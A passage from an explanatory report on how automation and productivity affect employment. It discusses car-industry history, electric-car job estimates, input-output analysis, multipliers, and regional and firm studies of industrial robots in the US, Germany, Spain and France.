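Hazlitt's figure for 1910 is nearly twice the official one, while his figures for 1920 and 1930 are lower than the official ones. He may have included salaried staff, which could explain his higher figures but not his lower ones. His figures also rise steadily through the 1930s, whereas the official figures fell during the Depression.

The official figures support his argument better than his own do, at least up to 1929. From 1909 to 1929, employment rose nearly sixfold, while the NBER's index of car production, which also covers bodies and parts, rose about 56-fold, so output per worker grew more than ninefold. At 1929 productivity, the industry could have made its 1909 output with about 8,000 wage earners instead of 76,000. The direct effect of better methods was therefore a loss of about 68,000 jobs, while growth in output added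 about 439,000.

Better methods did not create all of those 439,000 jobs. Some of the extra buyers had higher incomes or lived near new roads, and would have wanted a car even at the old price. But the industry probably could not have sold so many cars without cutting the labour in each one, since most families could not have afforded a car that took nine times as much work to build.

In Bessen's data, employment in car making later fell as productivity kept rising, much as it had in cotton and steel. Further automation followed, including industrial robots, most of which went into car plants.

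### Electric cars

An electric car has no engine block, exhaust or fuel system, and its motor has fewer parts than an engine. Since 2017, people have often repeated the claim that electric cars need 30 per cent fewer assembly workers. But electric cars also need large batteries, and a job estimate depends on who makes the batteries and where.

A German government advisory body, the Nationale Plattform Zukunft der Mobilität, produced one of the most alarming figures. Its *1. Zwischenbericht zur strategischen Personalplanung und -entwicklung im Mobilitätssektor* (2020) warned that Germany could have almost 410,000 fewer jobs in 2030 than it otherwise would. The report also gives lower estimates of 29,000 to 43,000 and of 79,000 to 88,000.

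The smaller estimates cover only the roughly 200,000 people who made powertrains (engines, gearboxes, motors and related parts) in Germany. The calculation starts from the labour needed to make each component, and assumes that production stays at 5.75 million powertrains a year while the fully electric share rises to 30 per cent.

| Assumptions | Change in powertrain workers needed, 2017–2030 |
|---|---|
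| 30 per cent electric, no productivity growth | −14% |
| Almost no electric cars, normal productivity growth | −27% |
| 30 per cent electric, normal productivity growth | −39% |

The switch to electric powertrains alone accounts for the loss of 29,000 to 43,000 jobs. The range of 79,000 to 88,000 also includes jobs lost to productivity growth, most of which would have disappeared even if everyone had kept buying petrol and diesel cars. The larger range therefore overstates the job losses caused by electric cars.

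The figure of 410,000 comes from a model of the whole German economy. The researchers ran the model twice, once with their standard forecast and once with 10 million electric cars on German roads by 2030, and compared employment. In the second run, vehicle manufacturing had about 240,000 fewer jobs and some other industries had about 200,000 fewer, while the remaining industries, including construction and electricity supply, had about 30,000 more.

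This estimate is already net, so adding the jobs in charging and electricity would count them twice. In the model, total employment rises at first, while carmakers invest in new plants and builders install charging points and strengthen the grid. Like the work of building machines, much of this work ends when the installation is finished. Replacing oil with electricity also raises employment in the model, but not by enough to offset the later losses.

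Most of the loss comes from imports. Based on conditions in 2017 and 2018, the researchers assumed that Germany would import many of its electric cars and battery cells. The advisory body's own report called the result an extreme scenario and noted that German carmakers had since invested heavily in electric cars, which justified a more optimistic view. Clean Energy Wire's *Reliance on imports for e-mobility could cause major job losses in Germany* likewise described 410,000 as the most pessimistic figure.

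A simple example shows why imports matter so much. Suppose an engine and gearbox take 10 hours of labour, while an electric motor and battery pack take 6 hours and the battery cells another 8. If a country imports the cells, it loses 4 hours of work on each car. If it makes them itself, it gains 4. The car is the same in both cases, and the world as a whole gains 4 hours. (The hours are invented.)

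American estimates differ for similar reasons. *Higher labor intensity in US automotive assembly plants* (Weng, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) summarises several. The Economic Policy Institute estimated that the United States could lose 75,000 jobs by 2030 without policies to promote domestic production of electric powertrain parts, or gain 150,000 if production were local. The Boston Consulting Group found that an electric car takes only about 1 per cent less labour than a conventional one when the whole production process is included. Using data from factory floors, Cotterman and colleagues found that an electric powertrain can take more than twice as much labour as a conventional one if the count includes battery cells.

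Weng and colleagues looked for American plants that had switched completely from conventional to electric cars. So that they could use county employment data, they included only plants that were the sole car assembly plant in their county, which left three. For each plant, they divided the number of workers by annual production and compared the most efficient year before the switch with the most efficient year after it.

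| Plant | Workers per 1,000 conventional cars | Workers per 1,000 electric cars |
|---|---|---|
| Alameda County, California (General Motors and Toyota, later Tesla) | 16 | 46 |
| Oakland County, Michigan (General Motors) | 17 | 31 |
| McLean County, Illinois (Mitsubishi, later Rivian) | 18 | 316 |

The Illinois figure is weak evidence about electric cars in general. Rivian had only just started mass production in 2022, when about 6,000 workers built about 18,000 vehicles. Any new carmaker needs extra workers while it learns to run a factory.

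Tesla's plant is a better test, because by 2022 the company had been building electric cars there for a decade and was making more than 450,000 a year. It still needed about three times as many workers per car as the previous owners did in their best year. But Tesla may do more of the work itself than they did. A carmaker that makes its own seats, for example, has more workers per car than one that buys them, even if both cars take the same total labour.

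The Michigan plant gives the fairest comparison because it is the only one that kept the same owner through the switch. Its number of workers per car nearly doubled, but the national average rose by a similar amount over the same period, from 17 in 2015 to 28 in 2021, and that average was almost entirely for conventional cars. Weng and colleagues attribute the national rise to larger vehicles. Electric cars at this plant therefore seem to have needed about as much assembly labour as conventional ones.

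These findings are strong evidence against the claim that assembly plants will need 30 per cent fewer workers. They do not contradict the German powertrain estimate, because most workers who make engines and gearboxes are not in the assembly plants that Weng and colleagues studied. Those workers could lose their jobs without any change in the figures. The figures also leave out most battery work. When Weng and colleagues included Tesla's battery workers in Nevada, the 2022 figure increased to 67 workers per 1,000 cars.

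More workers per car also does not necessarily mean more jobs. Employment at the Michigan plant fell after the switch because production fell. In California, the previous owners of Tesla's plant cut 4,700 jobs when they closed it in 2010, and Tesla employed more than 25,000 manufacturing workers by 2022. Electric cars did not cause the closure, which followed the financial crisis. Some of Tesla's customers would otherwise have bought cars from other American factories, so the 25,000 jobs gained in one county were not all additional jobs for the country.

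Employment in Germany's car industry has since fallen. The Federal Statistical Office counted about 721,000 workers at the end of September 2025, almost 49,000 fewer than a year earlier. The 2020 warning compared two possible versions of 2030 and did not predict yearly changes in employment, so this fall doesn't confirm it. German carmakers have also faced weak demand and strong Chinese competition, which would have reduced employment even without the switch to electric cars. To work out how many of the lost jobs were due to electric cars, an analyst would need to estimate how many cars of any kind Germany would otherwise have made.

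## How do economists trace job effects through supply chains and spending?

The German warning about electric cars included job losses in many industries that don't make cars, and counting carworkers would have missed them. Restrepo argues that growth at the firms that install a technology is also a poor guide to its total effect on jobs. To estimate that total, economists use input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, or statistical models that relate technology in one industry or region to employment in others.

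### Input-output analysis

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. The method starts with a table, A, of what each industry buys to produce a dollar's worth of output. Suppose an economy has only two industries, steel and machinery.

| Inputs | Per $1 of steel | Per $1 of machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Machinery | $0.20 | $0.25 |

The rest of each dollar, 60 cents in steel and 25 cents in machinery, goes to wages and profits.

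Final demand, f, is what buyers such as households, governments and foreign customers purchase for their own use. Suppose they buy $100 million of steel and $100 million of machinery. Producing those goods takes $70 million of steel and $45 million of machinery as inputs. Producing those inputs takes a further $36.5 million of steel and $25.25 million of machinery, and each later round is smaller.

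An analyst can add up all the rounds at once. Total output, x, has to cover what the industries use themselves, Ax, as well as final demand:

x = Ax + f

x = (I − A)^−1 f

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The Leontief inverse, (I − A)^−1, gives the total output needed for each dollar of final demand.

| Total output needed | Per $1 of steel for final buyers | Per $1 of machinery for final buyers |
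|---|---|---|
| Steel | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| Machinery | $0.40 | $1.60 |

To meet final demand of $100 million for each product, the economy has to produce $250 million of steel and $200 million of machinery. The analyst calculates employment by multiplying each industry's output by its labour per unit. If steelmakers need 4 workers per million dollars of output and machinery makers need 5, each industry employs 1,000 people.

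Now suppose machinery makers halve their labour per unit, to 2.5 workers. If final demand stays the same, so does total output, and 500 machinery workers lose their jobs while steel still employs 1,000. The method therefore gives only the direct effect when demand and the table A stay fixed.

Economists can use the same table to trace how the saving affects prices. If each worker earns $40,000, wages in machinery fall from 20 cents to 10 cents per dollar of output. If both industries pass on their savings in full, the price of steel falls by 4 per cent and the price of machinery by 16 per cent. Machinery falls by more than the 10-cent wage saving because its makers also buy machinery, and steel made with machinery. Final buyers save $20 million on the original quantities, which equals the wages the 500 workers used to earn.

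Suppose those buyers now want 50 per cent more machinery but no more steel.

| | Before | After, demand fixed | After, 50 per cent more machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery jobs | 1,000 | 500 | 700 |
| Steel jobs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,900 |

Higher demand restores 400 of the 500 jobs, half of them in an industry that did not change its methods. To restore all 500, final demand for machinery would have to rise by 62.5 per cent. Given the 16 per cent price cut, that implies a price elasticity of demand of about 2.8. With an elasticity of 1, about 350 of the 500 jobs would not come back in either industry.

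The table shows which industries would have to grow if people bought more machinery, but not how much more they would buy. The analyst has to find that elasticity elsewhere or assume it.

### Two early attempts

In the 1930s the Works Progress Administration, a US government agency that gave work to the unemployed, set up a National Research Project on re-employment and changes in industrial techniques. Its researchers compared the growth of output with the growth of output per worker and of the labour force. In 1937 they estimated that output would have to rise about 20 per cent above its 1929 level for unemployment to return to its 1929 level. Output reached that level in about 1940, but unemployment was still far higher than in 1929 because productivity and the labour force had kept growing. Wartime production then cut unemployment to below 2 per cent.

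Leontief and Faye Duchin applied input-output analysis to computers and robots in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986). They projected that with rapid automation the United States could make the goods it wanted in 2000 with over 20 million (11.7 per cent) fewer workers than with the technology of 1980. Their model included the work of building the new equipment, but it assumed the same final demand with and without automation, so it did not allow for people buying more when goods became cheaper.

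In 2000 American unemployment was about 4 per cent, and employment had grown by more than 35 million since 1980. These figures don't refute the projection, which compared the number of workers needed to make the same goods in two different ways. Leontief and Duchin's percentages imply that the country would have needed roughly 150 million workers even with rapid automation, more than the 137 million it had. A reader who saw only the headline figure of 20 million could easily have mistaken it for a forecast of unemployment.

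Their projections for particular occupations are easier to check. They expected clerical workers to fall from 17.8 per cent of the workforce in 1978 to 11.4 per cent in 2000. The share did fall, but more slowly than they expected, to about 14 per cent in 2000, although official definitions had changed in the meantime.

### Evidence from 19 countries

Autor and Salomons used past data to estimate how demand responds, instead of assuming it. Their data covered 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. They measured technological progress by total factor productivity, the growth in output that is not explained by increases in labour and capital.

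Productivity calculations include the number of workers, so an error in counting workers could create a false link between productivity and employment. To avoid this, Autor and Salomons replaced each industry's productivity growth with the average for the same industry in the other countries. They then compared this average with the industry's employment over the following five years.

They separated four channels:

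- **Own industry.** They estimated how an industry's employment changes when its own productivity rises. This loss is smaller than the direct effect, because it already includes any extra sales the industry makes.
- **Suppliers.** They used the Leontief inverse to work out how much each industry depends on every other, then estimated how its employment changes when its suppliers become more productive. The jobs in this channel are downstream, at the firms that buy the cheaper inputs.
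- **Customers.** They did the same for productivity growth among an industry's customers, which affects jobs upstream.
- **Final demand.** They estimated that when output in the rest of a country grows by 1 per cent, employment in an industry grows by about 0.6 per cent. They combined this with the amount that each industry's productivity growth adds to national output.

| Channel | Effect on total employment per year | Over 37 years |
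|---|---|---|
| Own industry | −0.22% | −8% |
| More productive suppliers | +0.35% | +13% |
| More productive customers | +0.05% | +2% |
| Final demand | +0.30% | +11% |
| Net | +0.48% | +18% |

The percentages are approximate because the estimates are in logarithms. The customer effect is too small to distinguish from zero, but the supplier effect alone outweighs the loss in the industries where productivity rose. For comparison, employment in these industries grew about 1.3 per cent a year on average.

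Much of the supplier effect came from telecommunications, wholesale trade, finance and transport, which sell to the service industries where most people work. Chemicals, metals and electronics also contributed, because their productivity rose quickly. A study of employment at telephone companies would have shown only the jobs lost to their rising productivity, because the jobs gained were at the offices and shops that paid less for their calls.

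Productivity growth, however, reduced labour's share of income by about 0.27 per cent a year, or 10 per cent over the whole period, equivalent to a fall from 67 per cent of income to about 61 per cent. Roughly half of the fall occurred in the industries where productivity rose, and none of the other channels offset it. Hourly pay still grew by about 1.7 per cent a year after inflation, so workers received a smaller share of a larger total. The effect was absent in the 1970s and appeared in the 1980s, but it does not explain why labour's share fell even faster after 2000.

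### How far to trust the net gain

The own-industry loss is the best-supported of these results. Autor and Salomons found a similar but less precisely estimated pattern when they measured innovation by patents. They did not repeat this test for the supplier and final-demand effects, so the evidence for those gains depends entirely on total factor productivity being a good measure of technology.

John Haltiwanger, in a comment published with the paper, doubted that measured productivity is a reliable guide to technological change. Between 1970 and 2007, it fell in 45 per cent of the American industries studied, and technology is unlikely to have gone backwards in nearly half the economy. Haltiwanger added that innovation can take much longer than five years to raise productivity, because new firms first experiment and many of them fail.

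The estimate of the final-demand effect is the least reliable. Countries where output grows quickly also tend to add jobs quickly, but either could cause the other. If a country's population grows, it will have more workers and therefore more output, even if its technology stays the same. In another published comment, Richard Rogerson argued that industry data cannot solve this problem, because adding up the effects across industries still requires separating the effect of productivity from everything else that changes a country's employment.

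In *Innovations and Work*, Lakkineni repeated the analysis for 12 of the countries, using data from 1995 to 2020. Lakkineni again found the own-industry loss and the fall in labour's share, but the supplier effect was no longer statistically significant. The final-demand effect disappeared once Lakkineni controlled for everything that affected a whole country in a given year. This is a very demanding test because those controls also remove most of the differences in national growth that the estimate depends on. The net effect on jobs was still positive but much smaller.

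Lakkineni suggests that newer technologies such as robotics and AI may create fewer offsetting jobs than older ones. The different countries, shorter period and changed method could also explain the gap. Either way, the own-industry loss is much more certain than the net gain of 18 per cent.

### Routine work in European regions

Total factor productivity covers every kind of improvement, from robots to better management. *Racing With or Against the Machine?* (Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn, 2016) examines a narrower change, the replacement of routine work by computers and other digital equipment. Routine tasks, such as record-keeping, follow set rules that software can carry out. The study uses data on 238 regions in 27 European countries from 1999 to 2010.

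Their model divides each region's economy in two. Tradable industries, such as manufacturing and finance, can sell to other regions, while non-tradable ones, such as restaurants and schools, serve local people. As equipment for routine tasks gets cheaper, the model changes employment in three steps:

1. Tradable firms use equipment in place of routine workers. This substitution effect is close to what "direct effect" means here.
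2. Their costs and prices fall, so they sell more and need more workers. This is the product-demand effect.
3. The extra sales raise incomes in the region, and people spend part of the money on local services, which hire. This is the local-spending effect.

Gregory and colleagues estimated how quickly employers were moving away from routine occupations, how easily firms could replace one kind of task with another, and how strongly customers responded to lower prices. From these estimates they calculated a loss of 9.6 million jobs from substitution and gains of 8.7 million from product demand and 12.4 million from local spending. Arntz and colleagues cited the net gain of 11.6 million beside their estimate of automatable jobs. It equals about half of the 23 million jobs that the 27 countries added over the period.

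Tradable industries lost 0.9 million jobs on net, so without local spending the overall result would have been a small loss. The entire gain came from businesses that, in the model, used none of the new equipment.

The size of that local gain depends on who gets the profits and where they spend them. The estimate of 12.4 million assumes that owners live in the region where their firms operate and spend their profits there. When Gregory and colleagues assumed instead that none of the profits came back to Europe, the local gain fell to 2.8 million and the net gain to 1.9 million. Neither assumption is realistic, but the machines and the direct loss are the same in both cases, so where owners spend their profits changes the net effect by almost 10 million jobs, more than the direct loss.

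### How the estimates changed

Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn (2019) revised the paper under the same title, and their numbers changed a lot. They distinguished between labour demand, the number of workers employers would want if wages stayed the same, and employment, the number they would have after wages adjusted. The 2016 paper had assumed that employers could find any number of workers at existing wages, which makes the two equal.

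| Effect, 1999–2010 (millions of jobs) | 2016 | 2016, profits leave Europe | 2019, labour demand | 2019, employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | −9.6 | −9.6 | −22.3 | −6.0 |
| Product demand | +8.7 | +8.7 | +33.6 | +9.1 |
| Local spending | +12.4 | +2.8 | +49.8 | +16.6 |
| Net | +11.6 | +1.9 | +61.1 | +19.6 |

(Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.) In the revised version, substitution removed more than twice as much labour demand as before, and the net gain was five times as large. One likely reason is that the estimated elasticity of demand for a region's goods, which measures how strongly customers respond to prices, rose from 0.9 to 1.5. Other versions of the 2019 estimate ranged from 0.5 to 2.2.

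The evidence in the model favours a net gain in employment, but the size of that gain is very uncertain. Gregory and colleagues give a 90 per cent range of 4 million to 102 million. For labour demand, the range is 13 million to 366 million, and the upper end is far more than the roughly 200 million people who worked in those countries outside farming and the armed forces.

Profits matter in the revised version too, where the gain in labour demand is about half as large if people spend only wages. The published journal article, by Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn-Weilage (2022), gives more attention to trade between regions. It again finds strong displacement and net employment growth, and the result still depends on how the gains are distributed. Over six years of revision, the estimated net effect changed in size but remained positive.

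A simpler comparison in the 2019 paper supports part of this account without relying on the model. Compared with other regions, those that started with more routine jobs tended to lose tradable employment and gain non-tradable employment, with no clear difference in total employment. This is consistent with jobs shifting from factories and offices to local services. But a comparison between regions cannot show whether employment in Europe as a whole rose or fell.

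### Local multipliers

The local-spending effect is closely related to the local multiplier, the number of jobs that appear in a city's non-tradable businesses for each job it gains in a tradable industry. If a software company that sells worldwide opens an office, its staff will spend some of their pay on haircuts, meals and dentists nearby. The economist Enrico Moretti compared American cities and estimated in 2010 that each new tradable job led to 1.6 local ones.

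Gregory and colleagues considered their result similar to Moretti's because 12.4 million divided by 8.7 million is about 1.4, but the two ratios measure different things. Moretti's is the number of local jobs added for each tradable job a city gains on net, whereas the European ratio leaves out the 9.6 million jobs lost to substitution. Applying Moretti's multiplier to the net change in tradable employment, a loss of 0.9 million jobs, would give a loss of about 1.4 million local jobs instead of a gain of 12.4 million.

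Multipliers can apply to job losses as well as gains. If 100 new tradable jobs bring 160 local jobs, losing 100 tradable jobs could eliminate 160 local ones. A report that applies the multiplier only to new jobs will make a technology's effect on employment look better than it is.

Even then, a multiplier based on factory closures may not suit a factory that automates, because automation leaves its owners or customers with more money. If they spend it nearby, local shops may lose little. If the owners are shareholders on another continent, the shops may lose almost as much as they would from a closure.

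City multipliers are also weak evidence about national totals. A study of Seattle will count a waiter who moves there from Cleveland as a gain, even if national employment does not rise.

### Crowding out

The main objection to job multipliers, whether local or from input-output tables, is that they don't account for crowding out. They are calculated as if idle workers were always available. In the steel and machinery example, steelmakers hired 200 people as soon as orders rose, at the same wage as before. If those people had all had jobs already, steelmakers would have had to offer higher wages, raising steel prices and reducing the extra orders. Multipliers therefore overstate job gains when the economy is near full employment.

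The 2019 European figures give an idea of how large this error can be. Gregory and colleagues assumed that a 1 per cent rise in wages brings in only 0.5 per cent more workers, a value taken from earlier research. On that assumption, an increase in labour demand equivalent to 61.1 million jobs creates 19.6 million jobs. The other two-thirds of the increase goes into higher wages, which benefit workers but should not be counted as jobs.

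The same correction shrinks the losses. Substitution reduces demand for labor by the equivalent of 22.3 million jobs but reduces employment by only 6 million, because lower wages lead employers to keep or hire some workers they would otherwise have done without. An analyst who allows for crowding out when counting gains but treats every displaced worker as permanently jobless makes the opposite mistake.

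Rogerson took the objection further with a simple model of many industries, in which the total amount of work depends on how much people want to work. Higher productivity raises wages, so an extra hour of work pays more, but people can also afford more time off. If these effects cancel out, rising productivity moves workers between industries without changing total employment. Rogerson noted that in many countries productivity grew steadily for decades while the share of people in work stayed roughly constant. On this view, roughly enough jobs appear in the long run to replace those lost, but their number depends on how much people want to work rather than on a multiplier.

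Reaching the long run can take a while, though. Rogerson also pointed out that people who lose their jobs in some industries often spend long periods out of work or retire early. In a region with many such people, a new employer can hire without taking workers from other firms, and wages are unlikely to rise much, so the assumptions behind a multiplier are much more realistic. Gregory and colleagues defended their original method on similar grounds, citing evidence that changes in labour demand in Europe mostly affected unemployment and the number of people looking for work, and had little effect on wages. The same evidence suggested that wages had become more responsive since 2008.

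A multiplier of 1.6 could thus be reasonable for a former mining town with high unemployment but far too high for a city where restaurants already can't find cooks. High unemployment also makes job losses last longer. If a factory in the mining town automates, the workers it lays off have few other employers to turn to, and the shops that relied on their spending have few other customers.

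## What do comparisons of regions, firms and workers show?

Input-output tables and multipliers depend on assumptions about how much more people buy when prices fall and how many people are available to work. Economists can avoid some of these assumptions by comparing regions, firms or workers exposed to a new technology with similar ones that were not. Many recent comparisons concern industrial robots. American regions with more robots lost jobs relative to other regions, German regions with more robots did not, and firms that buy robots usually grow. All three findings can be correct because each comparison measures only part of the total effect.

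### Robots in American regions

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied 722 American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. They counted as robots only machines that run without an operator and firms can reprogram for different tasks, such as welding, painting and packaging. This excludes looms and elevators, which each do only one thing. Between 1993 and 2007, the United States gained about one such robot per thousand workers.

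Nobody had counted the robots in each commuting zone, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated them from each zone's mix of industries. For each of 19 industries, they took the number of robots added per thousand workers and subtracted the number that would have kept pace with growth in the industry's output. They multiplied each result by the industry's share of the zone's employment, then added up the products. The total is the zone's exposure to robots, a different measure from the exposure scores that researchers give to occupations.

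Suppose carmakers added 40 robots per thousand workers, food processors added 5 and other industries added none. A town with 10 per cent of its workers in car factories and 4 per cent in food processing has an exposure of 4.2 robots per thousand workers. A town with 1 per cent in cars and 10 per cent in food has an exposure of 0.9. If robots reduce employment, the first town should do worse than the second.

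A region with more robots might also do worse for some other reason. If American carmakers bought robots because they were already in trouble, for example, car towns would have lost jobs anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore based their main measure on robots installed in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. An industry that automated in all five countries was probably responding to better robots rather than to a problem specific to the United States.

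This method would still fail if something else, such as competition from China, had hit the same industries in every country. The effect remained when Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for Chinese imports and the decline of routine jobs, and when they left out Detroit, the most exposed zone. Before 1990, when robots were still rare, the exposed zones were not doing worse than others.

They found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced a zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with other zones. With the margin of error, the employment effect is between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. Because many people don't work, one robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand people. A fall of 0.39 points is 3.9 jobs per thousand people, so each robot reduced employment in its zone by about six jobs, relative to other zones.

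The six jobs lost per robot are probably more than the robot itself replaced. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of three people, and much of the remaining loss came from local businesses that sold less. Employment fell in construction, shops and personal services as well as in factories. In one of their estimates, manufacturing accounted for only about a third of the jobs lost.

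### From six jobs per robot to three

The local estimate leaves out gains in other places. If robots in Michigan make cars cheaper, drivers in Arizona save money, and shareholders across the country may receive higher profits. Their spending can support jobs in every zone, including those without robots, so the difference between zones does not include those jobs.

To add these gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model in which commuting zones trade with one another. They assumed robots cut the cost of the tasks they take over by about 30 per cent. Other values, such as how readily customers switch between goods from different zones, came from earlier research. They then chose the remaining values so that the model reproduced their local estimates.

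| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | In a zone, compared with other zones | In the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | −0.39 points | −0.2 points |
| Wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs per robot | about −6 | −3.3 |
| Jobs, for 120,000 more robots | −756,000 | −400,000 |

Multiplying the local estimate by the number of robots would therefore give nearly twice the estimated national job loss. But the national estimate depends on the model as well as the data, and Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about it than about the local one.

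Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot replaces three workers, and they estimate a national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot. On that assumption, the indirect effect is slightly negative, because the jobs that cheaper goods and higher profits create do not quite make up for the losses at local businesses. If a robot replaces more than 3.3 workers, new jobs elsewhere must have offset some of the loss. The engineering studies and news reports they cite put the number of workers replaced at three to nine, depending on the task.

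### Why Germany looks different

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same approach to 402 German counties from 1994 to 2014. Germany used far more robots than the United States, and the average county gained an estimated 4.6 robots per thousand workers.

| Change in local jobs per robot | Germany |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −1.7 |
| Other industries | +2.0 |
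| Total | +0.3 |

German factories lost jobs, as American ones had, but other employers nearby added about as many. Nearly all the added jobs were in business services, such as computing, cleaning and security. Restaurants, hotels and hairdressers barely grew, so the gains came mainly from firms buying more services rather than from workers or owners spending more locally.

One possible reason is exports. The service gains came from robots in the car industry, which sells a large share of its output abroad. A German carmaker that cuts its costs can take customers from foreign competitors. In the ledger, the country similarly gained jobs once the competing frame maker was abroad.

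Dauth and colleagues also estimated that factory job losses in regions with above-average union membership were about a third of those in other regions. The estimates for both groups are imprecise, and the regions may differ in other ways. But robots in Germany did not cause mass layoffs, which would have hurt local shops and restaurants much more.

Some of the shift from factories to services may not have involved new work. If a carmaker dismisses its cleaners and hires a cleaning company, the statistics show jobs lost in manufacturing and gained in business services, even though the work is the same. Dauth and colleagues think automation may have accelerated this kind of outsourcing. To the extent that it did, the figures overstate both the factory losses and the offsetting jobs, but the total is unaffected.

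The total is also less certain than it looks in the table. Two margins of error can be calculated from the results, and the wider one runs from about four jobs lost per robot to about five gained. The gain in service jobs alone is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that Germany did better than the United States is therefore reasonable but not conclusive, and it does little to show whether robots created jobs in Germany overall.

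Dauth and colleagues used social security records to follow individual workers. People who already worked in manufacturing in 1994 were more likely to stay at the same plant if their region was more exposed to robots. About three-quarters of this increase came from people who changed occupations within the plant. On average, the new occupations were better paid and less routine.

More than half of the lost factory jobs were ones that young people would otherwise have taken after 1994. Many young people started in services instead, and in exposed regions more of them got university degrees and fewer completed apprenticeships. A count of dismissals would have missed these lost factory jobs because nobody had ever held them.

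Existing workers who stayed at their plants earned more as they moved into new tasks, but those who had to change plants or leave manufacturing earned significantly less. The average effect on earnings was close to zero because these gains and losses roughly offset each other.

### Firms that buy robots

Studies of individual firms usually find better results than studies of regions. In a study of robots in the Netherlands, Acemoglu (2025) notes that most firm-level research has found faster productivity growth and higher employment at firms that adopt robots, with examples from France, Spain, Canada, Denmark and the United States.

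But robots may not cause all of this growth. A firm that receives a large order may buy robots and hire people at the same time, and it might have hired more people without robots. Adopters also tend to be more productive than other firms before they buy any robots.

Between 1990 and 2016, Spanish firms that adopted robots increased their number of jobs by more than 50 per cent on average, while firms that never did so cut theirs by more than 20 per cent, according to Aarhus University's *Robots create more jobs*. When the researchers, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled the adopters, the estimated effect of robots fell to about 10 per cent. The two comparisons may not cover the same length of time, but other differences between the firms probably explain much of the original gap.

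The Spanish results also allow a rough estimate of the direct effect. Adopters' output rose by 20 to 25 per cent within four years, according to *Robots and firms*, VoxEU's summary of the research. If employment rose by 10 per cent, these firms could have made their original output with about 8 to 12 per cent fewer workers. Higher output more than offset that loss, so the adopter-level effect was positive.

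Some of the extra output replaced sales by other firms, an effect called business stealing. Koch and his co-authors found substantial job losses at Spanish firms without robots, as workers moved to the adopters. Acemoglu and colleagues had also found business stealing in France.

Business stealing makes firm comparisons misleading in another way. If adopters take customers from firms in the comparison group, those firms shrink, and the adopters seem to have grown more than they did.

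The French figures can illustrate this. Adopters employed 20 per cent of manufacturing workers, and their hours grew by 10.9 per cent. Suppose this figure is the difference in growth between adopters and other firms, and that hours and jobs change at the same rate. For industry employment to fall by 3.2 per cent, as Acemoglu and colleagues estimated, adopters would have to grow by about 5.5 per cent and other firms shrink by about 5.4 per cent. About half of the apparent growth at adopters would then come from the decline at their competitors.

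An estimate for a whole industry avoids this problem by including both groups. *Robots and Work*, a study of American manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022, reports that employment rose by 15 per cent at plants that adopted robots, compared with similar plants that did not. Job losses at plants without robots roughly offset these gains, so the effect on industry employment was negligible.

Even an industry estimate leaves out suppliers, customers in other industries and foreign competitors, so the French decline of 3.2 per cent could overstate or understate the national job loss.

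### Effects that reach everyone

These comparisons all measure a difference between two groups, so they cannot show a change that affects both equally.

Suppose robots eliminate 6 jobs per thousand people in a heavily exposed town and 1 per thousand in a less exposed town. Cheaper goods might then add jobs in both towns, or lower national spending might eliminate more.

| Change that reaches both towns | More exposed town | Less exposed town | Difference |
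|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | −1 | −5 |
| 4 jobs gained per thousand people | −2 | +3 | −5 |
| 8 jobs gained per thousand people | +2 | +7 | −5 |
| 3 jobs lost per thousand people | −9 | −4 | −5 |

An economist who compares the towns will find a difference of 5 jobs in every case, even though both towns gain jobs in one case and both lose jobs in two others. More towns or better data would make the estimate more precise but would not show which case is true.

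Comparisons of firms have the same limitation. Restrepo points out that a good firm-level study compares firms that face the same wages, prices and national demand. This isolates the technology's effect on one firm relative to another, but it leaves out any effect on wages, prices or demand in general, and so misses many of the offsetting jobs.

Dauth and colleagues acknowledge that regional comparisons measure national effects poorly. They still prefer these comparisons to methods that rely more on models, because it is clearer what the comparisons measure. Regional comparisons are a reasonable way to find out whether robots hurt some places more than others, but not to count all the jobs that robots create or remove.

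National employment also depends on interest rates and government policy. If robots reduce spending and employment, a central bank may cut interest rates to encourage borrowing and hiring, and a government may spend more or cut taxes. Even if these policies kept total employment unchanged, exposed regions could still do worse than others. Multiplying the regional loss by the number of regions would then overstate the national loss, but counting the jobs that these policies created as an effect of robots would also be a mistake.

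If most people keep working when wages fall, the lasting effect of new technology is lower pay instead of fewer jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo found signs of this when they extended their study to 2014.

| Estimated effect of robots | 1990–2007 | 1990–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost in a zone per robot, compared with other zones | about 6 | about 4 |
| National fall in the employment rate, per extra robot per thousand workers | 0.2 points | 0.15 points |
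| National fall in wages, per extra robot per thousand workers | 0.42% | 0.67% |

Over the longer period, the employment effect was smaller and the wage effect was larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages kept adjusting in the affected zones, which may have reversed some of the early job losses. A study that counted only jobs would have shown the harm shrinking while workers' pay fell further behind.

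Their model also implies that employment responds less to wages when the period is extended. For 1990–2007, a 1 per cent fall in real wages would reduce the number of people working by about 6 per cent. For 1990–2014, it would reduce the number by about 2.6 per cent. Both responses are much stronger than the 0.5 per cent that Gregory and colleagues assumed in their European study. With a response that weak, American robots would have affected wages more and employment less.

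### The telephone operators

Comparisons of places can also miss what happens to the people who live there. In 1920 the telephone company AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and switchboard operator was one of the most common jobs for young women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a board. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in exchanges serving more than half of the American telephone network, and callers began to dial numbers themselves.

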